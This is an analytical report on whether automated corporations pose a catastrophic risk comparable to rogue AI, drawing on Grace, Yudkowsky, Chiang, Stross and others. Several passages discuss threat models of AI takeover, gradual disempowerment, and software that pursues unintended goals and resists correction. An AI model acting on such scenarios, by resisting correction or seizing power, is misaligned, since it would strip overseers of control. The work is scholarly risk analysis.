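# Automated large firms as a catastrophic risk, compared with rogue AI

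## The claim and the terms it uses

Automated large firms are companies in which software takes over employees' work and, increasingly, their decisions. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that such firms could become a catastrophic danger in their own right. They point out that large firms already act on a scale no person can match and pursue aims that only partly overlap with what people need. They argue that automation makes these firms more capable and may also make them so hard to dislodge that nobody can correct them when they do harm.

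The better-known worry about AI is a rogue system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and resists or evades their control. An automated firm could be dangerous even if its software does exactly what managers bought it to do. The danger comes from how the firm makes money, what its competitors push it to do, and the weakness of the institutions that ought to stop it.

### The six premises

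The argument divides into six premises, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

1. Large firms act as agents with aims of their own.
2. Those aims diverge from human welfare.
3. Automation makes firms more capable.
4. Entrenchment removes correction: competitors, owners, courts and governments can no longer easily undo the firm's position.
5. The result could be a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale.
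6. That catastrophe would come more slowly than one caused by rogue AI.

The claims about agency and divergent aims have long been true of firms. If those traits were enough to cause a global catastrophe, the companies of the last century should already have caused one, and they have not, unless one counts climate change. The argument therefore depends mostly on automation and entrenchment, which are supposedly new.

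The divergence in the second premise is usually called misalignment, meaning a gap between the goals of an agent or organisation and the wishes of the people it affects or exists to serve. Some misalignment is easy to find, since every shop would like to charge more than its customers would like to pay. The argument depends on how wide the gap is and what a misaligned firm can do once it has more power.

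Automation and entrenchment may also have a common cause. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that a company that declines to replace its staff with faster and cheaper AI will lose to companies that do, much as a clothing maker with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. They then describe how people gradually become dependent on AI as they hand over one function after another for convenience, stop learning the skills involved, and eventually cannot take the functions back. If that is right, the process that makes firms more capable also reduces people's ability to correct them, and multiplying six separate probabilities would underestimate the risk.

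Unlike the other premises, the premise about speed isn't needed for the danger to be real, since the danger could also arrive quickly. Speed matters for the comparison with rogue AI. The premise leaves open whether slowness helps, by giving people time to react, or hurts, because there is never an obvious day on which to react.

### Organisations and automated firms

An organisation is a group of people acting together, along with the computers and software they use. The definition includes the computers because a bank without its ledgers and servers cannot function as a bank. Under this definition, automation changes the mix of people and machines in an existing organisation, and there is no particular point at which a company stops being a company and becomes an AI.

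The definition has two awkward consequences. First, it makes the third premise a little too easy to satisfy, since any ability of the software counts as an ability of the firm. A company can buy an excellent forecasting system but gain little from it if every forecast needs four layers of approval before anyone can act on it. The premise should therefore mean that the whole firm gets better at pursuing its aims. Second, a fully automated firm has owners and perhaps customers but no group of people acting together, so strictly speaking it is no longer an organisation. The label itself matters little, but this suggests that intuitions about ordinary companies may not apply to such a firm.

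*Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, distinguishes two kinds of automation that discussions of the subject often conflate. The first is the replacement of workers by machines, which Alexander considers familiar and well discussed. The second is the automation of corporations themselves, which he connects with the blockchain platform Ethereum while admitting that he knows little about it. A factory full of robots under human managers has automated much of its work but very few of its decisions. An automated firm, as this report uses the term, can involve both kinds of automation.

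### When a group counts as an agent

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that corporate agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. On their account, "the company wants to grow" can describe an aim of the company itself and is not just shorthand for what its directors or shareholders want. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on that work and sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which function as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

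A crowd does not meet the three conditions. The pedestrians on a street each have beliefs and goals, but attributing a goal to the whole group explains nothing further. List holds that even deliberate cooperation is not enough, since workers on strike remain individuals acting jointly. A market is a harder case, because prices combine information from thousands of traders and so look something like beliefs. But the wheat market is not trying to reach any outcome, and so would not look for another route to one if the first were closed. A company meets all three conditions. It keeps accounts and forecasts, sets budgets and targets, and tries another product when one fails. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

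If a market is not an agent, a harm that comes from competition among many firms may have no agent behind it, even though each firm is an agent.

List also denies that a firm's attitudes are simply the sum of its members' attitudes. He cites formal results showing that a group cannot, in general, reason consistently if it settles each question only by its members' views on that question. In extreme cases the group holds a view that no member shares. Suppose three directors agree to build a plant if and only if demand is high enough, the loan is cheap enough and the site is safe enough. The first director doubts only the demand, the second only the loan and the third only the site. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on each condition separately builds the plant, even though all three directors would vote no if asked directly whether to build it.

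Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, opposes List and Pettit's realist view that such groups are literally agents. This dispute probably matters less to the first premise than it seems to, because an argument about what firms will do only needs them to meet a weaker test, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed and List discusses. Under that test, something counts as an agent if treating it as one yields plenty of useful predictions.

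The dispute matters more for responsibility, and therefore for correction. List recounts the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy procedures throughout the company. The law focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company as responsible, and no one was held to account to a degree that seemed fitting. Correction fell short even though the firm was made up entirely of people and involved no sophisticated software.

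### Automation, autonomy and entrenchment

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic "hardware". He also notes that people constitute a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and set it going. A company of people cannot act unless some of its members act, so in principle its members can stop it if enough of them refuse. Automation weakens this check, because software that is already running may need little or no human input.

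How far it weakens the brake depends on the distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation means that software does the work. Autonomy means that no person can overrule the software, or that no person does. A lender has a lot of automation but little autonomy if software makes every loan decision and a manager can reverse any of them and regularly does. If the manager approves ten thousand decisions a day without reading them, the software is autonomous in practice, even though the manager has the formal power to overrule it.

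Human control does not guarantee safety either, because a firm's incentives can shape how people use that control. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, report that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that over-sensitive brakes would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

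Autonomy concerns people's control over the software inside a firm. Entrenchment concerns control over the firm itself. A firm is entrenched when competitors, owners, courts and governments can no longer easily undo its position. The worrying case is a firm with both traits, but either can occur without the other. A monopoly staffed entirely by people may be entrenched, and a fully automated start-up may soon go bankrupt.

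### Structural risk, rogue AI and catastrophe

The Uber crash example comes from the article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective on AI risk. They objected to sorting such risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories, they argued, direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Their counterexample is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped cause the war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

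They also offer a test. If changing one person's behaviour, by making the engineer more careful or the malicious user less malicious, would leave the level of risk about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. One of their examples directly concerns large firms. AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which would favour big companies and push markets towards monopoly.

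Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from a single accident or malicious act. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines it broadly enough to include reciprocal chains of events and asymmetries of power, and notes that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural. That view has some merit, since a developer may release an unsafe system because a rival is about to release one. But a category that includes nearly everything is too broad to separate automated firms from rogue AI. Kilian credits the researcher Sam Clarke with a more helpful distinction, between AI risks that have structural causes and risks that are not about AI but that AI partly causes. The danger from automated firms belongs mainly in the second group, because it is an old problem with corporations that AI makes worse.

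Hendrycks and colleagues classify AI risks by their source. They class the race to build and deploy AI as an environmental or structural cause, and rogue AI as an internal one, because the trouble lies in the system's own goals. They define rogue AI as systems that pursue goals against our interests, which is broader than the definition given above. In one of their scenarios, which begins with automated firms and ends with rogue AI, people gradually hand control to groups of AI systems that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. Under the narrower definition, software that maximises a company's profits as instructed, and obeys when someone switches it off, is not rogue however much damage it does.

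A catastrophe is harm on a global scale, and it is existential if it kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million more. It is widely considered the worst industrial disaster in history, but it was not a catastrophe in this sense. The fifth premise therefore predicts harm well beyond that of any recorded industrial accident, and the record of such accidents cannot by itself establish the premise.

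Automated firms could contribute to two related dangers, power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Power concentration is a small group of people gaining control over most others through force, law or markets. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power.

### Three uses of the comparison

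People who compare firms with AI are often arguing for quite different conclusions.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares AI to corporations and takes their track record as a reason to doubt the standard argument for existential risk from superhuman AI. The essay *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she chose the wrong organisations, since we should expect the largest risks from the most powerful ones, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. This reply also points to a gap in the argument about automated firms, because its first two premises are not specific to businesses.

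Others use the comparison to argue that firms are the real danger. *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI"), an early post on the forum LessWrong, describes corporations as AIs built out of people, with values that may differ widely from those of the people inside. However, according to the post, corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later made a related case about the danger of firms, which Alexander disputed.

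Still others hold that automated firms are a danger in addition to rogue AI. The Slate Star Codex essay imagines an economy that mines resources to expand and expands to mine more, as players do in a strategy game, though Alexander concedes that he probably went too far. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are more sober, make the stronger claim that a failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they mean military races as well as commercial ones.

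People holding any of the three positions can grant that firms are agents with imperfect aims. They disagree about what to conclude from the fact that firms have not yet destroyed the world. Doubters like Grace treat this as evidence about powerful misaligned agents in general. Someone who fears automated firms in particular treats it as evidence only about firms made of people, and thinks how far it applies to automated firms depends on what has been holding firms back.

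## Does the case for AI risk apply equally to firms?

Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, sets out what she takes to be the basic argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, then makes the same argument about corporations to test it. If the corporate version leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts, the AI version must be wrong or incomplete.

### The argument with its subject changed

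The basic case has three steps. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it tries to bring about particular outcomes. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. And if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it. The corporate version runs as follows, with the main reasons Grace carries over:

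1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Pursuing goals is economically valuable, and something that already has goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently.
2. What corporations want is likely to be about as bad as an empty universe. It is hard to find a useful goal that isn't deadly when someone pursues it to the limit, and easy to find one that is useful for a while and deadly later. It is also hard to give a corporation any specific goal at all.
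3. If most corporations have bad goals, the future is likely to be bad. Either a corporation destroys humanity quickly through superior technology and strategy, or corporations gradually accumulate power because they are far more intelligent than individual people.

The second step hardly needs rewriting to apply to firms, because even in the AI version Grace's example of a goal that is useful now and deadly later is "maximize company revenue". Other parts fit less well. One reason to expect AI systems to have the wrong goals is that machine learning may instil goals other than the ones developers trained for, and nobody trains a corporation that way. A rough equivalent is that a board may set a bonus to encourage good service and find that staff pursue the bonus instead. Grace admits that a couple of parts don't carry over, but doesn't think the argument depends on them.

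Grace accepts that the corporate version of the argument points to real problems, but observes that we don't generally consider them existentially deadly. One could reply that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. Grace answers that the original argument then needs premises about these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Being powerful, goal-directed and misaligned would not be enough to imply catastrophe.

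Grace concludes that AI risk is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how one would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her project, AI Impacts, still treats the challenge as open. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which it published, lists the need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk as a counterargument. A reader of AI Impacts responded with a link to a page by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how corporations differ from superintelligences.

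### Two ways to read the result

The exercise shows only that three claims cannot all be true: that the argument is sound, that firms satisfy its premises, and that firms are not an existential danger. Grace doubts the first, but someone could instead accept the first two and conclude that firms are an existential danger.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* finds it pretty obvious that some corporations could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check, and adds that people worried about the climate might think they already do. The commenter argues that large companies have caused harm on a massive scale when it was profitable, and would do so more often if they faced fewer penalties. The American stock market has also become more concentrated, and if that continued for long enough, the decisions of a few firms could affect the whole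 world. When another reader asked for a probability, the commenter declined to give one and could not describe the exact mechanism, but pointed out that the mechanism of an AI takeover is speculative too. That is fair, but the argument depends almost entirely on the condition that nobody keeps the firms in check.

The fact that no company has yet caused a global catastrophe doesn't by itself show that firms are safe. Britain opened company registration to more or less anyone in 1844, 182 years ago. If companies had carried a constant 1.6 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in each of those years, the world would still have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through the whole period unharmed. Yet a risk of that size adds up to about 80 per cent over a century. People are confident about firms mainly because they know roughly what firms can do. They know, for example, that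 a soft drinks company has no means of killing everybody.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also rely on the difference in capability. They think most of the gaps Grace describes are either answered elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, people keep building more capable AI systems until some of them could overpower humanity. Corporations have no clear way of becoming that capable, because each one contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult.

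This answer works well for firms made of people, but less well for automated firms. Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. They apply this to humans and AI working together as well as to AI alone, such as when an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out. An automated firm is a combination of this kind. If firms are limited by the difficulty of coordinating people, software that does more of the work could raise that limit. They also concede that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though they expect this to happen far more slowly than AI improves.

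The critic who told Grace to look at governments instead of companies can point to a more alarming record. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever held power over everybody, and none seems to last forever, so the critic leaves open whether governments' record supports the case for AI risk or undermines it. The critic asks us to imagine contact with a second Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. If its inhabitants wanted to know whether large organisations were dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about companies.

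Modern companies have a fairly mild record partly because governments restrain them, so that record is weak evidence about how an entrenched firm would behave if governments could no longer do so. For example, governments wouldn't let a company keep nuclear weapons, but some companies plausibly would keep them if they could. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, so being a company doesn't prevent an organization from holding military and political power.

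Some people use companies to argue for AI risk, often when talking to friends or relatives who assume that a superintelligence would be harmless. A company is more capable than any one person and consists entirely of people, most of whom want to treat others well. Yet Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and Purdue Pharma did not disclose what it knew about how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. If an organisation of mostly decent people can end up with aims like these, we shouldn't expect a machine to have good aims by default.

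A handful of scandals isn't enough to establish how wide the gap usually is, but the argument does support the second step of the basic case. Grace doesn't really dispute that step for firms. She describes their goals as clearly not aligned with human goals, but adds that the two overlap enough that many people are broadly glad corporations exist. Both sides could be right about firms, since misalignment may be normal and a fair amount of it may be survivable. But we can't learn from firms how much is survivable once the misaligned party is stronger than everyone who might correct it.

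### Runaway capitalism and AI

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and, to pick as many as possible, destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that technologists find this believable because the AI behaves like the technology companies they already know, which pursue market share and ignore the damage.

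Chiang's essay claims that firms lack what psychologists call insight, which here means the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have this ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang also thinks no one outside the firms makes up for this lack. He is far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence, and complains that these companies avoid antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers.

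Chiang claims that fears about AI are probably sincere but don't reflect a real threat. He thinks billionaires who stopped at nothing to reach their own goals assume that a superintelligent machine would do the same. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), a reply on the blog Digitopoly, complains that readers never find out whether Chiang considers AI a problem. He does deny the threat, but the complaint is understandable because he spends so little of the essay defending that denial.

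Alexander answered in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* on Slate Star Codex. He agrees that corporations resemble future AI systems, because both optimise for something narrower than what humans value, but he denies that this is a reason to doubt the danger from AI. He points out that stars resemble fusion power plants, which doesn't mean that fusion power plants will never exist. He also distrusts the claim that the theory of AI risk is a projection, because anyone who looks for resemblances between a theory and the people who hold it will find some. He adds that the theory came from Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, rather than from Silicon Valley tycoons.

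Alexander is right about the logic, and Chiang's view of firms arguably makes his view of AI harder to defend. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to destroy civilisation yet never ask whether it should. But a corporation employs thousands of people who can ask that question, and by his own account it carries on anyway. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, though the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand what people want without acting on it.

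Chiang has other reasons for doubting the danger from AI. He considers superintelligence so poorly defined that one might just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves obscure theorems. In a later *New Yorker* article, described in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argues against an intelligence explosion, in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. Neither argument depends on comparing AI with firms, and someone who rejects both can still accept his view of capitalism.

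Several of Alexander's readers made similar points in the comments. One remarked that Chiang's essay would count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, which is the opposite of what Chiang thinks. Another suggested that the two dangers belong together, because the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that put money first. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this idea, treating the power of firms as one more reason to worry about AI. It responds to people who say we could just unplug a dangerous AI by arguing that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

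### Slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a December 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) offers a milder version of the comparison. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and looks to their history for clues about how newer kinds of AI will behave. He doesn't believe in a coming superintelligence either. He thinks that people who expect one have reinvented Christianity, and in 2017 he saw little evidence that human-like AI was on its way. But he doesn't use the resemblance to corporations as evidence against superintelligence.

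His examples help decide between the two readings of Grace's argument. Cars had four-wheel brakes only as an option in the 1930s, and seat belts were still not standard in the 1950s. Regulation changed that, although cars were still killing about 1.25 million people a year when he spoke. In other cases regulation arrived late. A European Union rule on website cookies came in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking visitors. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service in 2017, eight years after its founding, when it had already spread around the world.

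If the case for AI risk is overstated, we should find many cases like the seat belt, in which powerful organisations with poor aims did damage and outsiders corrected them, and correction should keep working as the organisations grow. If firms are more dangerous than people assume, their good behaviour should depend heavily on who is watching them. Similar firms should do much more harm where the state is weak, and correction should take longer as firms become larger and faster. Tax may be an example of this second possibility. The LessWrong commenter notes that governments struggle to tax multinational companies because so much money is at stake that the companies can afford teams of accountants to reduce the bill. A firm that could buy general intelligence in bulk could search much harder for loopholes.

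### Whether a firm has a single goal

All of these arguments treat firms as having goals, and some treat making money as a firm's only goal. This matters because the basic case for AI risk works best for what Grace calls a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever it believes will best satisfy a fixed set of preferences. For many preferences, such an agent has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which may mean nearly everything. Much weaker systems can still look goal-directed. Grace imagines a range of thermostats, all meant to keep a room at 68 degrees. They run from an ordinary one, through one that intelligently opens and closes the windows, to one that buys research and builds a mining empire.

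A firm is somewhere between the ordinary thermostat and the mining empire. Stross describes companies as designed to maximise the return to shareholders, and argues that every company, whatever its official purpose, must make money or else go bust or be taken over by a competitor. He compares making money to breathing, which is a good comparison but counts against the idea that firms are maximisers, since people need to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as possible. Once a firm has earned enough to survive, it can do many different things. A firm can also increase revenue at the expense of profit. According to Stross, Uber subsidised its drivers to put competitors out of business, which sacrifices profit now for growth and perhaps for profit later.

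Later in the same talk, he says companies have several agendas at once: their official purpose, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge. The last is limited, because a company can remove a chief executive who damages it. Lower-level staff also have their own interests. The Uber engineers who switched off a test car's emergency brakes did so partly to keep their unit open, and it's far from obvious that switching them off benefited Uber's shareholders.

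Most employees also have a fairly narrow job. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace points out that an employer wants people to know their role, stick to it, and not interfere with the rest of the company. A firm of such people can make money reliably without searching very hard for strange new ways to make more.

The law affects a firm's goals less than one might expect. Stross agrees with the writer Cory Doctorow that companies' supposed duty to put profit above everything else is a lie. If they are right, executives can pursue other goals, but nothing obliges them to choose better ones. Safety rules change what is profitable but not the firm's desire for profit. A carmaker that fits seat belts only because the law requires them would have no reason to continue if the law were repealed.

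Competition pushes firms back towards profit, since those that neglect it tend to fail or get bought. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017. But selection can favour several traits at once. Grace's interviewers suggested that AI systems with long-term goals would win out in the end. She agreed that there was such an effect but questioned how strong it was compared with others. She noted that cows don't have very long-term goals, yet there are plenty of them because they are delicious. A firm may likewise survive because customers like it or because a government protects it. Competition is also weakest for entrenched firms, so the firms we would most like to predict have the most freedom to pursue goals other than profit.

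Firms have goals, and money is reliably one of them, but few firms come close to maximising anything. A firm with several goals can still be dangerous, because its pursuit of growth and its chief executive's vanity may both harm the public. But mixed goals make a firm less effective at pursuing any one of them, which is part of what Jenner and Treutlein mean when they say that people in a corporation only partly share its aims. Replacing employees with software that has no career to protect and no opinion about the company's plans might remove much of that inefficiency.

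## What limits a firm made of people, and which limits automation removes

Mixed motives are only one limit on a firm made of people. Yudkowsky lists several others in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an explanatory article on Arbital. He was answering people who say that corporations are already superintelligences. He argues that the comparison can't show that superintelligent machines would be no more dangerous than companies, and that anyone who calls companies the real danger must first show that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. His list is also useful for thinking about automated firms, because most of its items describe ways in which people hold back the firm they work for, and we can ask what happens to each one when software does the work instead.

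AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* sorts the same material using a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A system could be superintelligent because it thinks faster than people, combines many minds, or has thinking of a higher quality. Companies come closest to the second type. They can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because that work splits into pieces that one person can handle.

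### Speed

A company can't think faster than its staff, since hiring more people doesn't make any of them quicker. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, explains this using the networking terms throughput and latency. Throughput is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency is how long a single piece of work takes from start to finish. Posting someone a disk full of data gives enormous throughput, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Similarly, a large insurer may process a million claims a year and still take six weeks to settle one. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why companies can be controlled, because governments, though slow themselves, can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

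Automation removes the limit on thinking speed but not the time a firm spends waiting for things outside it. Suppose a new product takes 100 days to develop, with 60 days of thinking and meetings and 40 days of waiting for laboratory tests and deliveries. If software does the first part a hundred times faster, the total falls to just under 41 days, which makes the firm about two and a half times as fast. A firm that trades shares waits for very little, so it could speed up far more than one that tests drugs on patients. Regulators don't become faster unless they automate too.

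### Work that does not divide

Tasks differ in how easily they can be divided among many people. Yudkowsky contrasts designing a passenger aircraft with playing the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and it would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

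Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. If so, a firm's size is a good guide to how much it can build, but not to how cleverly it can plan.

Automation removes this limit only in fields where a single system can outthink the best person the firm could have hired. The number of copies matters much less. Since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a company has been able to win at Go by running a program instead of hiring a player. But AISafety.info points out that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and a firm running ten thousand copies of a system about as good as an ordinary physicist has the same problem.

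### Pooling judgement

Even when somebody in a company knows the right answer, the company may not act on it. One remedy is an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies have set one up. A company's share price often falls sharply after it does something stupid, which suggests that outsiders could see the mistake. For long-term strategy, where nobody can settle the bets soon enough, he knows of no method for combining many people's judgement into something reliably better.

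AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports, from a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which compares a firm with its best member, because a group can outperform its average member and still do worse than its best one.

Miles has a toy model of how much a company gains by asking more people. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of the ideas score between 80 and 120. The company collects one idea from each person and uses the best. With ten people, the best idea averages about 131 points. With a hundred people it averages about 150, and with a thousand about 165. (Miles's own simulation gave lower figures, around 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand,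 but they flatten out in the same way.) Each step requires ten times as many people as the one before and brings a smaller improvement.

The model also overstates what companies can do, as Miles points out, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that managers can recognise the best one. In AlphaGo's match against Lee, a commentator took the program's thirty-seventh move in one game for a mistake, but the move pretty much won the game. A committee of human experts would almost certainly have turned that move down if an employee had suggested it.

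Automation weakens this limit but may not remove it. Software can produce a thousand proposals for very little money and pass information directly to other software. But copies of one system tend to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If three quarters of the variation in quality is common to all the copies, the best of a thousand proposals averages only about 132 points, roughly the same as the best from ten people working independently. And if the people at the top still choose among the proposals, the firm can't use an idea that is too good for them to recognise. The owners can avoid this only by letting software choose, which means giving up the ability to judge the choice.

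### Divided motives

An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she fears prosecution or wants more time with her children. Economists call this the agency problem. It arises whenever one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has his own interests and usually knows more about what he is doing than the principal does. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and managers have it with staff. The firm loses the value of whatever the agent fails to do, and it also pays for supervision and bonuses to make him do it.

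The agency problem costs shareholders money but is often good for everyone else. Yudkowsky imagines a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. Even if the plan worked, much of the benefit would go to the company, while the people who arranged the murder would run the greatest legal risk. He also notes that much of the pressure on companies to obey the law falls on directors and managers personally. A chief executive who could go to prison for a crime has a reason not to commit it, even if it would raise the company's expected earnings.

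Automation would remove the motives that make a firm inefficient, but also those that make people cautious, such as fear of prison. Courts can still punish the owners and any remaining managers if someone can show what they knew. That may become harder when they have only told the software to increase profits and let it choose the methods.

But automation doesn't fully remove the agency problem. Employment contracts never list everything an employer wants, and the instructions and training that shape an AI system are incomplete in the same way. A firm's software could pursue something slightly different from what the owners meant, and have far more information than they do about what it is doing. In a mild case the firm wastes money, but if the software also resists correction, it is a rogue AI inside a company.

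### Employees who refuse

The last restraint is that the people who make up a company don't want to die. Yudkowsky grants that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world. But even a tobacco company's staff might balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. He can imagine a board talking itself into carrying out such a plan, but he doesn't think most companies, most of the time, act against the personal interests of every executive, employee and shareholder.

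Refusal by employees protects people best against plans that would hurt the employees themselves. It is much weaker against harm to strangers, especially if the harm is slow or each employee contributes only a small part. Tobacco companies have found enough staff to keep operating, and Volkswagen found people to rig its emissions tests. So the safe record of companies made of people may be some evidence about the risk of extinction, which no workforce would knowingly help cause, but much weaker evidence about the risk of serious damage short of that.

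This restraint also depends on how many people a plan needs. Suppose a scheme needs 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. If software does most of the work and the scheme needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real employees aren't independent, since they take cues from one another and companies tend to hire people who fit in, so the first figure overstates how hard large conspiracies are. But a firm that needs fewer people still has fewer who could refuse to take part.

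Employees can refuse harmful orders, and full automation removes this limit more completely than any other on Yudkowsky's list, unless someone deliberately restores it. A developer could train its systems to refuse orders that would cause serious harm, and such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened junior employee. But every copy would have the same blind spots, so an order that got past one would get past all of them. A firm that disliked the refusals could also look for a less scrupulous supplier.

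### Why firms stop growing

Something must also limit how big a firm gets. Economists have puzzled over this since Coase asked, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), why firms exist at all. Prices direct people's work in a market, but inside a firm a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to. Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

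Coase gave three reasons why one giant firm doesn't do everything, even if firms save money in this way. The cost of managing each additional activity may rise as the firm grows. Managers with more to look after may make worse use of people and machines. And a large firm may have to pay more for what it needs, for instance because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

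Automation could make firms bigger or smaller, because it can lower both the cost of managing work and the cost of using markets. Coase said that changes which improve managerial technique tend to make firms bigger, and cheap software that does the managing would be such a change. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it lowered that cost more than the cost of managing. Suppose a carmaker makes its own seats because managing the work costs £5 per seat, while finding and dealing with an outside supplier would cost £6. If AI cuts the cost of managing to £2.50 and nothing else changes, the carmaker will bring still more work in-house. But if AI also cuts the cost of dealing with suppliers to £2, the carmaker should buy its seats from someone else.

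The business school IMD emphasises that AI also makes it cheaper to buy from other firms. An AI agent can find a supplier, negotiate the terms, draft the contract and monitor delivery, and the cost of these tasks used to be a reason for keeping work inside the firm. In Coase's theory, a firm's size depends on how that cost compares with the cost of organising the work internally. Both are falling, so the theory doesn't predict whether automated firms will be larger than today's.

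### How messages decay

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) gave a more specific reason why firms get harder to manage as they grow. Orders travel down through layers of managers and information travels up, and both pick up errors at each step. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture from one person to the next. In one experiment, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Bartlett's participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

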